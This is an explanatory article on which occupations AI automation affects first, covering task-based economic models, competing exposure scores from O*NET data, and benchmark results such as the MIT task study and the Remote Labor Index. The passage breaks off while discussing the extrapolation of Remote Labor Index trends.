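# Which professions AI automation affects first, how fast, and how unevenly

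## Tasks, occupations and the steps from AI capability to a lost job

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people did before. For most of its history it changed farms, workshops and factories, and from the 1970s it also changed the more repetitive office work. Artificial intelligence (AI) extends automation to more office and professional work. Here, AI mostly means software that has learned from large amounts of data to read, write, calculate and program. Economists, governments and workers want to know which occupations AI will affect first, how quickly, and how much the effect will differ between fields.

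Several steps lie between AI being able to do a task and the people who do it losing their jobs, and the effect can shrink or stall along the way. Tracing these steps requires describing work in more detail than a job title does.

### What an occupation consists of

A task is a single piece of work, such as checking an invoice. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, and a machine may be good at some of them and useless at others.

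The standard inventory for the United States is O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a database that the Department of Labor maintains through surveys of workers and occupational experts. Since its 2020 revision, O*NET has listed 1,016 occupational titles, with task statements for 923 of them. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) counts 18,796 task statements in a recent release, roughly twenty per occupation. A sales representative for services has fifteen, including negotiating prices and keeping customer records. Each task is rated for importance and relevance to the job, so researchers can give central tasks more weight than marginal ones.

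Each occupation also links to a code in the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), the six-digit system the US government uses to report employment and wages. The first two digits mark the broad group, such as 23 for legal work, 41 for sales and 43 for administrative and clerical work. Insurance claims and policy processing clerks are 43-9041. Researchers can use the code to link a list of tasks to the number of people who do them and what they earn. The match is imperfect because O*NET is slightly more detailed than the SOC. For example, O*NET separates accountants from auditors. In *The Future of Employment*, the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne (2013) had to average such entries before they could add pay and employment figures.

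A bigger difficulty is that the tasks in an occupation change while its title stays the same. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) estimated that changes in tasks could explain about 60 percent of the shift in US demand towards college-educated labour between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations, which a count of job titles would miss.

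### Exposure, automation, complementary use and displacement

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. It is not a forecast of job losses. Brookings, a Washington think tank, notes in a review of research on AI and the labour market that several clerical and office occupations rank high on exposure but low on current use of AI.

Automation means that AI or another machine does a task in place of a person, though not necessarily in the same way. For example, a cash machine automates paying out money. It cannot verify a signature or make polite conversation, as Autor and colleagues observe, but it took over much of the bank teller's work.

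In complementary use, which some sources call augmentation, AI helps a person who still does the task. For example, a good search tool for past cases helps a lawyer write a better brief.

Displacement means that automation reduces the number of people working in an occupation. This can happen through layoffs, but also when a bank stops replacing tellers who retire. If the bank instead automates note counting and keeps all its tellers to sell loans, no displacement has occurred.

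### One claims clerk, step by step

A hypothetical insurer has 100 claims clerks, each working a 40-hour week. A clerk spends 16 hours entering details from claim forms and checking them against the policy, 8 hours writing to claimants for missing documents, 10 hours on the phone, and 6 hours on disputed or unusual claims. These figures, and the ones that follow from them, are invented to show how the steps combine.

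**Capability.** AI can do the form-checking and the letters, which take 24 of the 40 hours, so the job is 60 percent exposed if exposure is weighted by time.

**Reliability.** Suppose the AI has a success rate of 90 percent, so nine in ten results are good enough to accept. Nobody knows in advance which results are wrong, so a clerk has to check every file. If checking a file takes a quarter of the time that processing it used to take, the checks take six hours and redoing the failures takes another 2.4. The saving drops from 24 hours to 15.6, or 39 percent of the week. If checking took as long as processing, there would be no saving. Verifiable work, whose correctness someone can check quickly and reliably, therefore keeps more of the saving.

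**Cost.** The insurer then compares the wages for 15.6 hours with the cost of the software, of connecting it to old policy records and of the mistakes that slip through. The result varies by place. Frey and Osborne cite evidence that cotton production mechanised first in Britain in the eighteenth century because British wages were high relative to the price of capital.

**Adoption.** Firms may still wait years for a budget, a legal opinion or trained staff before they adopt a system that would pay for itself. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) cites a 2015 survey of German firms about "Industrie 4.0", a government programme to digitise and connect industry. Only 18 percent of the firms were familiar with the concept, and 4 percent had started a project or were about to.

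**Reorganisation.** After adoption, each of the 100 clerks has 15.6 spare hours, but all of them still have jobs. To cut posts, the insurer has to regroup the work, for example by putting some clerks on the telephone all day and others on checking. Sixty-one clerks could then do what 100 did. The insurer could instead keep the posts as they are and let everyone spend longer on disputed claims. Arntz and colleagues argue that workers mostly adjusted to earlier computers in this second way, by moving their time towards tasks that the machines complemented.

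Gupta and Kumar think that AI agents, which use software tools to carry out a whole sequence of steps toward a given goal, will break this pattern. In their example, a bookkeeping agent closes the monthly books at 80 percent of a human's quality, and one reviewer catches the remaining errors across fifty such agents. Such a firm would have reason to abolish the role and keep a small team for exceptions. The example is an argument about incentives and isn't based on an observed firm. It also depends on the reliability step, because one person can supervise fifty agents only if their errors are quick to find.

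**Demand.** Cheaper claims handling may let the insurer cut premiums and sell more policies. If claims then rise by 10 percent, the insurer needs 67 clerks instead of 61. The effect of price on demand varies widely between products.

**Hiring and pay.** The insurer now has 33 posts too many. If ten clerks leave each year and it replaces none of them, it can cut those posts in a little over three years without dismissing anyone, but people who would have applied for those jobs lose out. Pay could rise because the remaining clerks handle harder cases, or fall because more applicants compete for each opening.

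Finally, suppose that insurers employing half the country's claims clerks go through all these steps and the rest do not. The occupation shrinks by about a sixth, although AI could do 60 percent of the work. The gap between those two numbers can change even if exposure stays at 60 percent. If the AI succeeded 99 percent of the time and spot checks took a twentieth of the original time, the first insurer would need about 48 clerks instead of 67.

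### How expectations turned over

Autor and colleagues gave economists their dominant account of computers and work for the following decade. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. They expected computers to replace people in routine tasks, which included record-keeping, calculation and repetitive assembly. They expected computers to strongly complement tasks such as medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading and managing, and to have little effect either way on truck driving and janitorial work.

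The model behind this is short. Output Q comes from routine labour R, nonroutine labour N and computer capital C:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Here β, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of nonroutine work. Because R and C are added together, computers are a perfect substitute for routine labour, and the wage for a unit of routine labour cannot stay above the price of the computing that would replace it. When that price falls by 1 percent, the routine wage also falls by 1 percent, and nonroutine pay rises relative to routine pay by about 1/β percent. Some workers then move to nonroutine tasks, and computers take over the routine work they leave.

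US data moved in the predicted direction. On a percentile scale of jobs' task content, fixed to 1960 levels, the average for routine cognitive work fell by 8.7 points between 1970 and 1998, while the average for nonroutine interactive work, such as managing, rose by 11.5. Industries with more routine work in 1960 also later adopted more computers, though the routine share alone explained only about a tenth of the variation in adoption between industries.

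The theory assumed that a computer could do a task only if someone could write down the rules for it, and for many skills nobody can. The paper quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "We can know more than we can tell." It describes nonroutine cognitive tasks as not "(yet)" lending themselves to computers, and a footnote mentions that pattern-recognition software was under development. Machine learning systems pick up skills from examples and so don't need written rules, which removed much of the reason for expecting professional work to be safe from automation.

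Frey and Osborne started from that change and argued that legal writing and truck driving would soon be automated. They expected three kinds of task to remain hard to automate: perceiving and handling objects in untidy surroundings, creative work, and work that needs social intelligence. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as fully automatable or not. They then trained a statistical classifier to predict those labels from nine O*NET variables, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to estimate the probability of computerisation for all 702 occupations in their data. Occupations with a probability above 0.7 held 47 percent of US employment. Medium-risk occupations held 19 percent and low-risk occupations 33 percent.

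| Occupation | SOC code | Probability in Frey and Osborne |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 41-9041 | 0.99 |
| Insurance claims and policy processing clerks | 43-9041 | 0.98 |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 23-2011 | 0.94 |
| Heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers | 53-3032 | 0.79 |
| Dishwashers | 35-9021 | 0.77 |
| Computer programmers | 15-1131 | 0.48 |
| Interpreters and translators | 27-3091 | 0.38 |
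| Mathematicians | 15-2021 | 0.047 |
| Writers and authors | 27-3043 | 0.038 |
| Lawyers | 23-1011 | 0.035 |

Frey and Osborne's 47 percent covers only the first step in the claims clerk example. They wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated, and they gave the time horizon as "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". The figure nevertheless became famous as a forecast of job losses.

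In their validation, the classifier reproduced held-back hand labels well, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that the judges labelled occupations consistently, but it is only weak evidence that the labels were right. The classifier also disagreed with some of them. For example, the judges had labelled waiters as not automatable, but the classifier gave waiters a 0.94 probability of being automatable.

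Arntz and colleagues objected to treating everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. Bookkeeping clerks had a Frey and Osborne score of 0.98, yet only 24 percent of them did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople had a score of 0.92, yet only 4 percent worked without either. Arntz and colleagues used an international survey in which workers report their own tasks to estimate how Frey and Osborne's scores varied with those tasks, then predicted a new score for each worker. Only 9 percent of US workers had a predicted score of 0.70 or higher. The average across 21 OECD countries was also 9 percent, ranging from 6 percent in Korea to 12 percent in Austria.

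The drop from 47 percent to 9 somewhat overstates the effect of the change of method, because the two studies used different data. *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2017) reports a fall from 38 percent to 9 in a like-for-like comparison. Part of that fall may be statistical, since predictions from a regression cluster closer to the middle than the scores they are fitted to, so fewer of them cross a fixed threshold of 70 percent. The lower figure also still depends on the 2013 judgements about what machines could do, because the new method corrects only how Frey and Osborne spread those judgements over workers.

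Those judgements have held up less well than the arithmetic. Both studies found the risk concentrated among people with low pay and little education, but most exposure measures published since 2020 show the opposite. Gupta and Kumar report that Eloundou and colleagues, who scored tasks against the language model GPT-4, found the heaviest exposure in well-paid occupations that require a degree. Brookings likewise describes AI as more likely than earlier waves of technology to affect professional white-collar jobs. Gupta and Kumar's own ratings of AI show why. On a scale from 0 to 1, they give it 0.95 for written comprehension and 0.10 for manual dexterity. These estimates come largely from benchmark tests, but on any similar ranking a dishwasher looks safer than a lawyer, the reverse of the order in the table. The claims clerk's position hardly changes, because the old theory counted reading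 forms and writing letters as routine, and language models do both well.

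## How occupations are scored for exposure to AI

To score an occupation, researchers have to decide what counts as AI being able to do a task, who judges that, and how to combine the judgements into a score. They have chosen differently, and their choices change which occupations rank as most exposed.

### The half-the-time test

Much later work builds on the scores from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, a team from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and two other research institutions. They took 19,265 tasks from O*NET and asked whether a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind ChatGPT, would cut the time a person needs for the task by at least half at equal quality. Quality counts as equal if the person receiving the work would not notice or care that an LLM had helped. Raters gave each task one of three labels:

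- **E0:** an LLM would not halve the time, or would lower the quality.
- **E1:** an LLM alone, in a chat window, would halve the time.
- **E2:** an LLM alone would not, but it would with extra software that developers could build around it, such as a tool that searches a firm's records. Tasks that need image tools also count here.

The team calls the 50 percent threshold somewhat arbitrary. They set it high because they expected the fastest adoption where AI saves a lot of time, and because they guessed that real savings would fall short of the raters' estimates.

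An occupation's score is the share of its tasks labelled E1 plus half the share labelled E2:

exposure = E1 + 0.5 × E2

The half weight allows for the investment that the extra software would take. Here is the calculation for an invented occupation, an assistant in a lettings agency:

| Task | Label | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Write advertisements for flats | E1 | 1 |
| Answer applicants' emails | E1 | 1 |
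| Summarise applicants' references | E1 | 1 |
| Match rent payments to bank records | E2 | 0.5 |
| Book viewings in the firm's calendar | E2 | 0.5 |
| Update the property database | E2 | 0.5 |
| Sort and caption photographs | E2 | 0.5 |
| Show flats to applicants | E0 | 0 |
| Check flats for damage | E0 | 0 |
| Hand over and collect keys | E0 | 0 |

The points add up to 5 out of 10, so the score is 0.50. Eloundou and colleagues also report a lower bound that counts only E1, here 0.30, and an upper bound that counts E2 in full, here 0.70. Most of their results give double weight to tasks that O*NET marks as core to the job. If the assistant's three in-person tasks were core and the others supplementary, the score would fall to 5/13, or 0.38.

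The score is therefore not quite the percentage of a job that AI can do. An occupation also scores 0.50 if a chatbot could halve the time for every task, but only with extra software.

Human raters and the language model GPT-4 labelled the tasks separately and agreed about 66 percent of the time. The human raters knew LLMs well but did not come from a wide range of occupations, so they may have misjudged work they had never done. On the main score, 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent in occupations with at least half exposed. Occupations that depend on programming and writing tended to score higher, and those that depend on science and critical thinking lower.

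In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) later averaged the task scores for each of 923 occupations, giving each task equal weight. Mathematicians scored highest, at 1.000, because all 11 of their listed tasks were labelled E1. Dishwashers, pile-driver operators, short-order cooks and dozens of other manual occupations scored 0.000. Averages for broad occupational groups ranged from 0.069 in construction and extraction to 0.741 in computer and mathematical work.

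Mathematicians score low on Frey and Osborne's scale but have a perfect score on the newer one, while dishwashers show the opposite pattern. Insurance claims clerks score high on both, with 0.833 on the newer scale, where lawyers are in the middle at 0.432. Mathematicians got a perfect score because raters expected an LLM to at least halve the time needed for each of 11 briefly described tasks. This does not mean that an LLM could do a mathematician's job in 2023.

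### Counting only the tasks that people bring to AI

A task can pass this test without anyone using AI for it. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic therefore combined Eloundou and colleagues' ratings with records of how people use Claude, the company's AI model. They call the result observed exposure.

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, set out the formula. A task scores zero unless it passes two tests. It must have a feasibility rating of at least 0.5, meaning E1 or E2, and it must appear at least 100 times in work-related Claude traffic, which is about 0.0025 percent of the total. The traffic includes both conversations and requests that companies' software sends to Claude automatically. A task that passes both tests gets a score between 0.5 and 1:

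task score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (share of use that is automated)

If Claude always does the whole task, the task's score is 1. If Claude only helps a person do it, the score is 0.5. The occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the time each task takes.

Suppose Claude answers lettings emails without human help (a score of 1), half of its use for advertisements is automated (0.75), and it only assists with references (0.5). If the other four feasible tasks hardly appear in the traffic and all ten tasks take equal time, the lettings assistant's observed exposure is 2.25/10, or about 0.23, compared with 0.50 on the original test.

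Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers are also near the top, at 67 percent. About 30 percent of US workers are in occupations that score zero, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders. In computer and mathematical occupations as a whole, LLMs could in theory speed up 94 percent of the work, but Claude covered only 33 percent. The 94 percent is not comparable with Frank and colleagues' 0.741, because Massenkoff and McCrory weighted tasks by time and occupations by employment.

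Some of the gap reflects a real delay in using AI. For example, an LLM could speed up authorising drug refills, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude do it. They list legal limits, software requirements and the need for human checks among the possible reasons. Some of the gap also comes from the data, because work that people do with other companies' AI counts as zero. The formula also misses new abilities because, as Mouchel and colleagues point out, a task rated E0 in 2023 scores zero however often people now use Claude for it.

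### Official categories and a score for robots

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the government's employment projections, released its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* in August 2026. They sort 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. BLS combined five existing sources and did not rate any tasks itself.

Three of the sources estimate what AI could do: Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, a similar set that Eisfeldt and colleagues produced with the older model GPT-3.5, and an index by Felten, Raj and Seamans. For that index, survey respondents judged whether ten AI applications, such as translation and image recognition, were related to the abilities that jobs require. The other two are Massenkoff and McCrory's observed exposure and a measure of how people use Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot.

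BLS first converted every score to a percentile, the share of occupations that score lower on the same source. It then took the median of the three theoretical percentiles and the median of the two usage percentiles. An occupation with theoretical percentiles of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60 and usage percentiles of 0.70 and 0.50 would have medians of 0.80 and 0.60. Finally, a clustering algorithm grouped occupations with similar pairs of medians into the four categories.

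The categories are relative, so an occupation rated "very high" is highly exposed compared with other occupations, but AI can't necessarily do most of the job. The categories are also dated, since the theoretical sources assume AI no better than that of mid-2023. The five sources are less independent than they appear, because Eisfeldt and colleagues reused Eloundou and colleagues' test, and the observed exposure measure uses the same 2023 ratings in its feasibility filter.

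These measures mostly concern software. Dishwashers score zero because a language model cannot do their job, but a robot might be able to. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, October 2026) provides a separate measure for robots. The researchers identified 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects and moving over different terrain, from 78 academic, industry and standards documents. An LLM rated how closely each capability relates to each of 52 human abilities in O*NET, such as manual dexterity, and the researchers added up the ratings for each ability. An occupation's exposure is the average of these totals over its abilities, weighted by how important each ability is to the job and how much of it the job needs.

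Pile-driver operators, who scored 0.000 on the LLM test, rank first out of 774 occupations for exposure to robots. Sewing machine operators rank second and heavy truck drivers seventh. University teachers of foreign languages rank last, and telemarketers are near the bottom. Across 22 job families, the correlation between the robot ranking and a ranking by exposure to language models is −0.93, where −1 would be an exact reversal. Robot exposure is also higher in jobs that pay less and require less education.

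Airline pilots rank fourteenth, which shows how loosely this measure tracks what robots can do now. Sartor and colleagues left out current hardware, cost and safety rules, and they describe the scores as an upper bound. They also mention an alternative index by Legate-Yang and Massenkoff, who rated physical tasks against robots developers have already demonstrated. That index should be a better guide to the next few years, but a worse one to what more general robots might eventually do.

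### How far the scores disagree

Steele and Cruz (2026) compared seven measures, including one of their own, in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*. Besides those already described, they included Webb's measure, which matches the wording of AI patents to task descriptions, and one by Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, who had survey respondents rate how suitable work activities are for machine learning.

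| Measure | Main evidence | Most exposed occupation | Exposure and pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Expert labels for 70 occupations | Telemarketers | Falls with pay |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | Survey ratings of activities | Mechanical drafters | No clear relation |
| Webb | AI patents | Wastewater treatment operators | Rises with pay |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Survey ratings of abilities | Genetic counsellors | Rises with pay |
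| Eloundou and colleagues, automation score | GPT-4 ratings of tasks | Telephone operators | Rises with pay |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Claude use on feasible tasks | Computer programmers | Rises with pay |
| Steele and Cruz | Claude and ChatGPT use | Data warehousing specialists | Rises with pay |

Measures of AI exposure disagree on which occupation is most exposed, even when they come from the same dataset. Mathematicians rank highest when researchers average Eloundou and colleagues' main score, but telephone operators rank highest on that team's separate rating of how fully an LLM could automate each task.

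Steele and Cruz's measure and Massenkoff and McCrory's agree most closely, with a correlation of 0.89, and both draw on Claude data from 2025. The indexes from Eloundou and colleagues and from Felten, Raj and Seamans also agree fairly well, although Eloundou's team rated tasks and Felten's rated abilities. The three oldest measures barely agree with each other or with the newer ones. Some disagreement is expected, because patent counts and chat logs measure different things. Steele and Cruz average five measures to deal with the disagreement, but it isn't clear what that average measures. Their own score also depends on assumed numbers, such as the assumption that AI could do 80 percent of the work in the tasks people most often bring to Claude.

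Scores built on usage depend on whose usage researchers observe. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4 percent of US employment, but *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that they account for 32 percent of conversations on the consumer version of Claude and 52 percent of its use through companies' own software. The mix of users also changes quickly. Between the first set of Claude data, from December 2024, and the fifth, from February 2026, 42 percent of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking.

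Yin and Ogut rebuilt observed exposure with usage data from different platforms and put each version into the same statistical model of US employment after 2022. The size of the estimated effect varied by a factor of 1.9. When they switched from data on consumer use of Claude to data on company use, the estimate went from negative to positive, although the positive estimates were not statistically significant. Economists who use such scores to study employment may therefore be measuring differences between platforms as well as between jobs.

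When Yin and Ogut reweighted the scores to match the actual workforce, customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers replaced statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries at the top of the ranking. The new top three are all large occupations, so the ranking now partly reflects how many exposed workers an occupation has rather than how exposed each job is. The rebuilt scores may also overstate the problem with the original measure, because Yin and Ogut weighted occupations by their share of conversations, while in Massenkoff and McCrory's formula extra conversations make no difference once a task has passed the threshold.

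The choice of rater matters too. Mouchel and colleagues had seven openly available AI models rate 18,796 tasks, using an updated description of what AI systems can do along with recent news and research. On the same sample of tasks, the most cautious model gave an average exposure of 0.205 and the most generous 0.369. The team then combined the ratings, giving more weight to the models that best matched observed Claude use, and compared the result with the 2023 GPT-4 scores:

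| Occupation | GPT-4 ratings, 2023 | Combined ratings, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Court reporters | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| General paediatricians | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Market research analysts | 0.50 | 0.89 |

These changes come from the new instructions, the background material and the weighting, as well as the choice of models. The order of occupations changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between the old and new scores. The broad contrast between office and manual work is therefore fairly reliable, but the scores of individual occupations may not be.

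The half weight for E2 has an even larger effect on headline figures. Using the 2023 ratings, Mouchel and colleagues counted the US workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5. The count is 5.5 million if E2 tasks get no weight, 36.2 million with the usual half weight, and 74.1 million with full weight. The right weight depends on how much credit to give for software that nobody has built yet, so no data can settle it.

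### Do the scores predict anything?

Exposure scores are a fairly good guide to which broad kinds of work AI can do. Sartor and colleagues compared the Felten index with tests by Mertens and colleagues, in which experienced workers judged whether LLM output on tasks from their field was good enough to accept. Across 22 job families, the correlation between exposure and the share of tasks that LLMs completed acceptably was 0.91. Legal work was the main exception, ranking second for exposure but tenth in the tests. LLMs looked able to save time on 85 percent of legal tasks, but workers accepted only about half of the results.

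The scores do worse at distinguishing among tasks already rated feasible. Mouchel and colleagues tested whether the 2023 ratings could identify which of these tasks people use Claude for. The ratings scored 0.543, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, while the newer ensembles of models scored between 0.64 and 0.67.

Employment is a harder test of exposure scores. Massenkoff and McCrory found that BLS's projection of an occupation's growth from 2024 to 2034 was 0.6 points lower for each additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure, but they found no such relation for Eloundou and colleagues' scores alone. Yin and Ogut found that reweighting to match the actual workforce removed 45 percent of the association with observed exposure. These results compare exposure with forecast growth, not with jobs lost.

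In 2026, the economist Gad Levanon compared two of the indexes with employment growth between 2023 and 2025 in 29 groups of white-collar occupations, adjusted for the growth of the industries that employ them. The correlation between exposure and growth was +0.28 for the Felten index and +0.05 for Eloundou and colleagues' scores. It should be clearly negative if exposure led to job losses. Clerical jobs shrank, while many managerial, engineering and scientific jobs with high exposure scores grew.

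With 29 groups, a correlation must exceed about 0.37 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Levanon also left out manual work, which removes the largest differences in exposure. The industry adjustment could hide an effect that shrinks a whole industry evenly, and the figures include little data from 2025. Still, they don't support using either index to rank white-collar jobs by their risk of near-term decline.

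A common reply is that exposure scores were never meant to predict job losses. Eloundou and colleagues defined exposure without distinguishing AI that helps workers from AI that displaces them, and BLS states that its categories are not an employment forecast. A manager and a records clerk can have the same score even if AI makes the manager more productive and the clerk redundant.

Levanon largely accepts this and aims the criticism at researchers who compare employment with exposure, find no relation and conclude that AI has had no effect. If some exposed occupations grow while others shrink, the average can be close to zero even when AI is changing both. A negative correlation would not prove that AI reduced employment, because exposed jobs have other things in common. Steele and Cruz cite a study by Lambert and Schindler in which the jobs generative AI could do were largely those people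 could do from home, with a correlation of 0.7. Lambert and Schindler concluded that remote work explained the fall in entry-level hiring better than AI did.

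## How fast AI is improving at different kinds of work

Exposure scores rest on what raters think AI could do, and many of the ratings date from 2023. Researchers have since given AI models real pieces of work and judged the results. The best models of 2026 have a success rate of 12 percent on one of these tests and 86 percent on another. Success rates rose on all three tests that have comparable results from two dates, but at very different speeds.

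### Single written tasks

The broadest test comes from MIT's FutureTech research group. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues collected 12,078 realistic examples of 6,648 O*NET tasks. They chose tasks on which, by GPT-4's estimate, a language model would save at least 10 percent of a worker's time. Five models from a pool of 41 answered each example. People with experience of the work rated the answers from 1 to 9, judging how a manager would see them. A rating of 7 or higher means a manager could use the answer without edits. An 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better.

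Across all the models, 60 percent of answers scored at least 7, about 50 percent scored at least 8, and 27 percent scored 9. The raters also estimated how long each task takes a person, which for most tasks was between one and ten hours. The models did worse on longer tasks, but only a little. The fitted curve for answers scoring at least 7 is:

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes the task takes a person)

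Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. They are 0 at a success rate of 50 percent and 1 at 73 percent. On the curve, the success rate falls from 63 percent for a one-hour task to 57 percent for a ten-hour task and 53 percent for a 40-hour task.

The crashing wave and rising tide in the title describe what can happen when such a curve moves. If the curve is steep, models nearly always succeed at tasks below a certain length and nearly always fail above it. A better model raises that limit, and AI quickly goes from useless to reliable for people whose tasks were just beyond it, which is the crashing wave. If the curve is flat, a better model succeeds slightly more often at tasks of every length. Workers then have more warning, but few written tasks stay out of reach for long. Mertens and colleagues conclude that progress looks like this rising tide.

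METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found something closer to a wave in 2025. METR measures a model by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that the model completes half the time, and this length was growing fast. The tasks came mainly from software engineering and research and took people from seconds to several hours. Mertens and colleagues put the slope of METR's curve of success rate against task length at −1.08, four times as steep as their own. Making a task ten times longer would cut a 60 percent success rate to 34 percent on METR's slope and to 53 percent on theirs.

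Mertens and colleagues checked whether METR's very short tasks or errors in their own time estimates could explain the difference, and found both explanations unlikely. They think the type of work matters more. METR's tasks, such as finding a subtle bug, tend to have one right answer, so a single wrong step can ruin the result. In contrast, a training plan for new staff can still be useful if one paragraph is weak.

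The design of the MIT test may also have flattened the curve. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, and answers could be no longer than 700 words. A person doing a week-long task may spend much of that week finding information that the prompt supplied. Mertens and colleagues point out that the word limit could have had the opposite effect by holding models back on long tasks. Even so, task length is probably more of an obstacle in a workplace than it was in this test.

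Success also varied by type of work. This selection from the 22 job families pools all the models, including the older ones:

| Job family | Answers usable without edits | Average task length | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | not distinguishable from zero |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | −0.29 |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 13.7 hours | −0.18 |
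| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours | −0.28 |
| Education and library | 61.0% | 7.5 hours | −0.15 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours | −0.14 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours | not distinguishable from zero |

Repair work comes first only because the test left out purely physical tasks. The 69 percent says nothing about fixing a boiler.

Mertens and colleagues compared leading models from 2025 with those from 2023 and 2024. The newer models did better by about the same amount on short and long tasks, whereas larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks. The newer models' gains were also broadly similar across job families, with a few exceptions, so no office field was pulling far ahead of the others in this test.

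In the second quarter of 2024, the best models succeeded on 60 percent of tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, they succeeded on just over 70 percent. At that pace, the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, and by 2030 models would have success rates of 88 to 97 percent on most such tasks. Mertens and colleagues regard this projection as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

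The study also reports that the length of task a model can do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. This is the same progress as the yearly gain in success rate, expressed as task length. The length grows quickly because success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, so a small rise in success greatly increases the feasible length. If success rates fell as steeply as on METR's curve, the same yearly gain would double the length only about every 11 months. Employers who need reliable work would have seen little of this growth, because at a success rate of 80 percent, the feasible length never exceeded about five minutes during the study.

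### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI on complete commissions because clients usually pay for more than a 700-word answer. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers from the online marketplace Upwork and bought examples of their past work. The final set has 240 projects, some of them from other sources. The projects span 23 Upwork categories and include architectural plans, product designs, animations and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

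An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished project. Human evaluators compare the result with the professional's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

Manus, the best agent on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* in October 2025, succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects, or six out of 240. The leaderboard lists poor quality as a reason for 46 percent of the early failures and incomplete work for 36 percent, and some projects failed for more than one reason. Most of the successes were in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

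By July 2026 the best score had risen to 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved that score, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3 percent. Early reports, including one on July 6 in the newsletter Import AI (2026), gave 16.1 percent for Fable 5, but both makers of the index now give 15.8 percent. The earlier figure covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 explained in *AI打工大排行* (2026).

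Outside software, how long a task takes a person seems to be a poor guide to whether AI can do it. On the Remote Labor Index (RLI), AI success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with the hours a professional had needed. Current models fail at some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game, but finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. The Center for AI Safety therefore decided against summarising RLI results by task length, which is how METR summarises results for software.

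Checking the work was also difficult. The Center built an AI judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on earlier models, but the judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture should have shown the project's 3D model, which was crude and untextured. Noticing this requires opening the 3D file, so a firm that used AI for such work would still need a person who could do that.

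AI's cost is also close to a freelancer's. The evaluators capped spending on Fable 5 at $150 per project. If every attempt reached the cap, each accepted project would cost about $950 in AI use, compared with an average of $633 for the human work. The actual AI cost is lower because many attempts cost less than the cap, but it doesn't include the time someone spends finding the good results.

### Extending the trend to 50 percent

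AI's success rate on the projects rose from 2.5 percent to 15.8 percent in about eight months. On the log-odds scale, that is a rise from −3.66 to −1.67, or about 0.25 a month. At that pace, AI would reach 0 on the scale, which means completing half of the projects, in just under seven more months, by about February 2027. If the success rate instead kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, AI would reach half in spring 2028. Log-odds suit success rates better because they allow for slow change near 0 and 100 percent, but two data points are too few to show which path progress will follow.

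The first data point is also imprecise. If the 240 projects are a random sample of such work, six successes are compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 5 percent. That uncertainty alone widens the seven-month estimate to a range of about five to eleven months.

A bigger problem is that the evaluators changed the agent software in the July update. The previous record was 4.2 percent, so almost three quarters of the gain in log-odds came with that update. The spending limit for each project rose from $30 in October to $50 in July, or $150 for Fable 5. 
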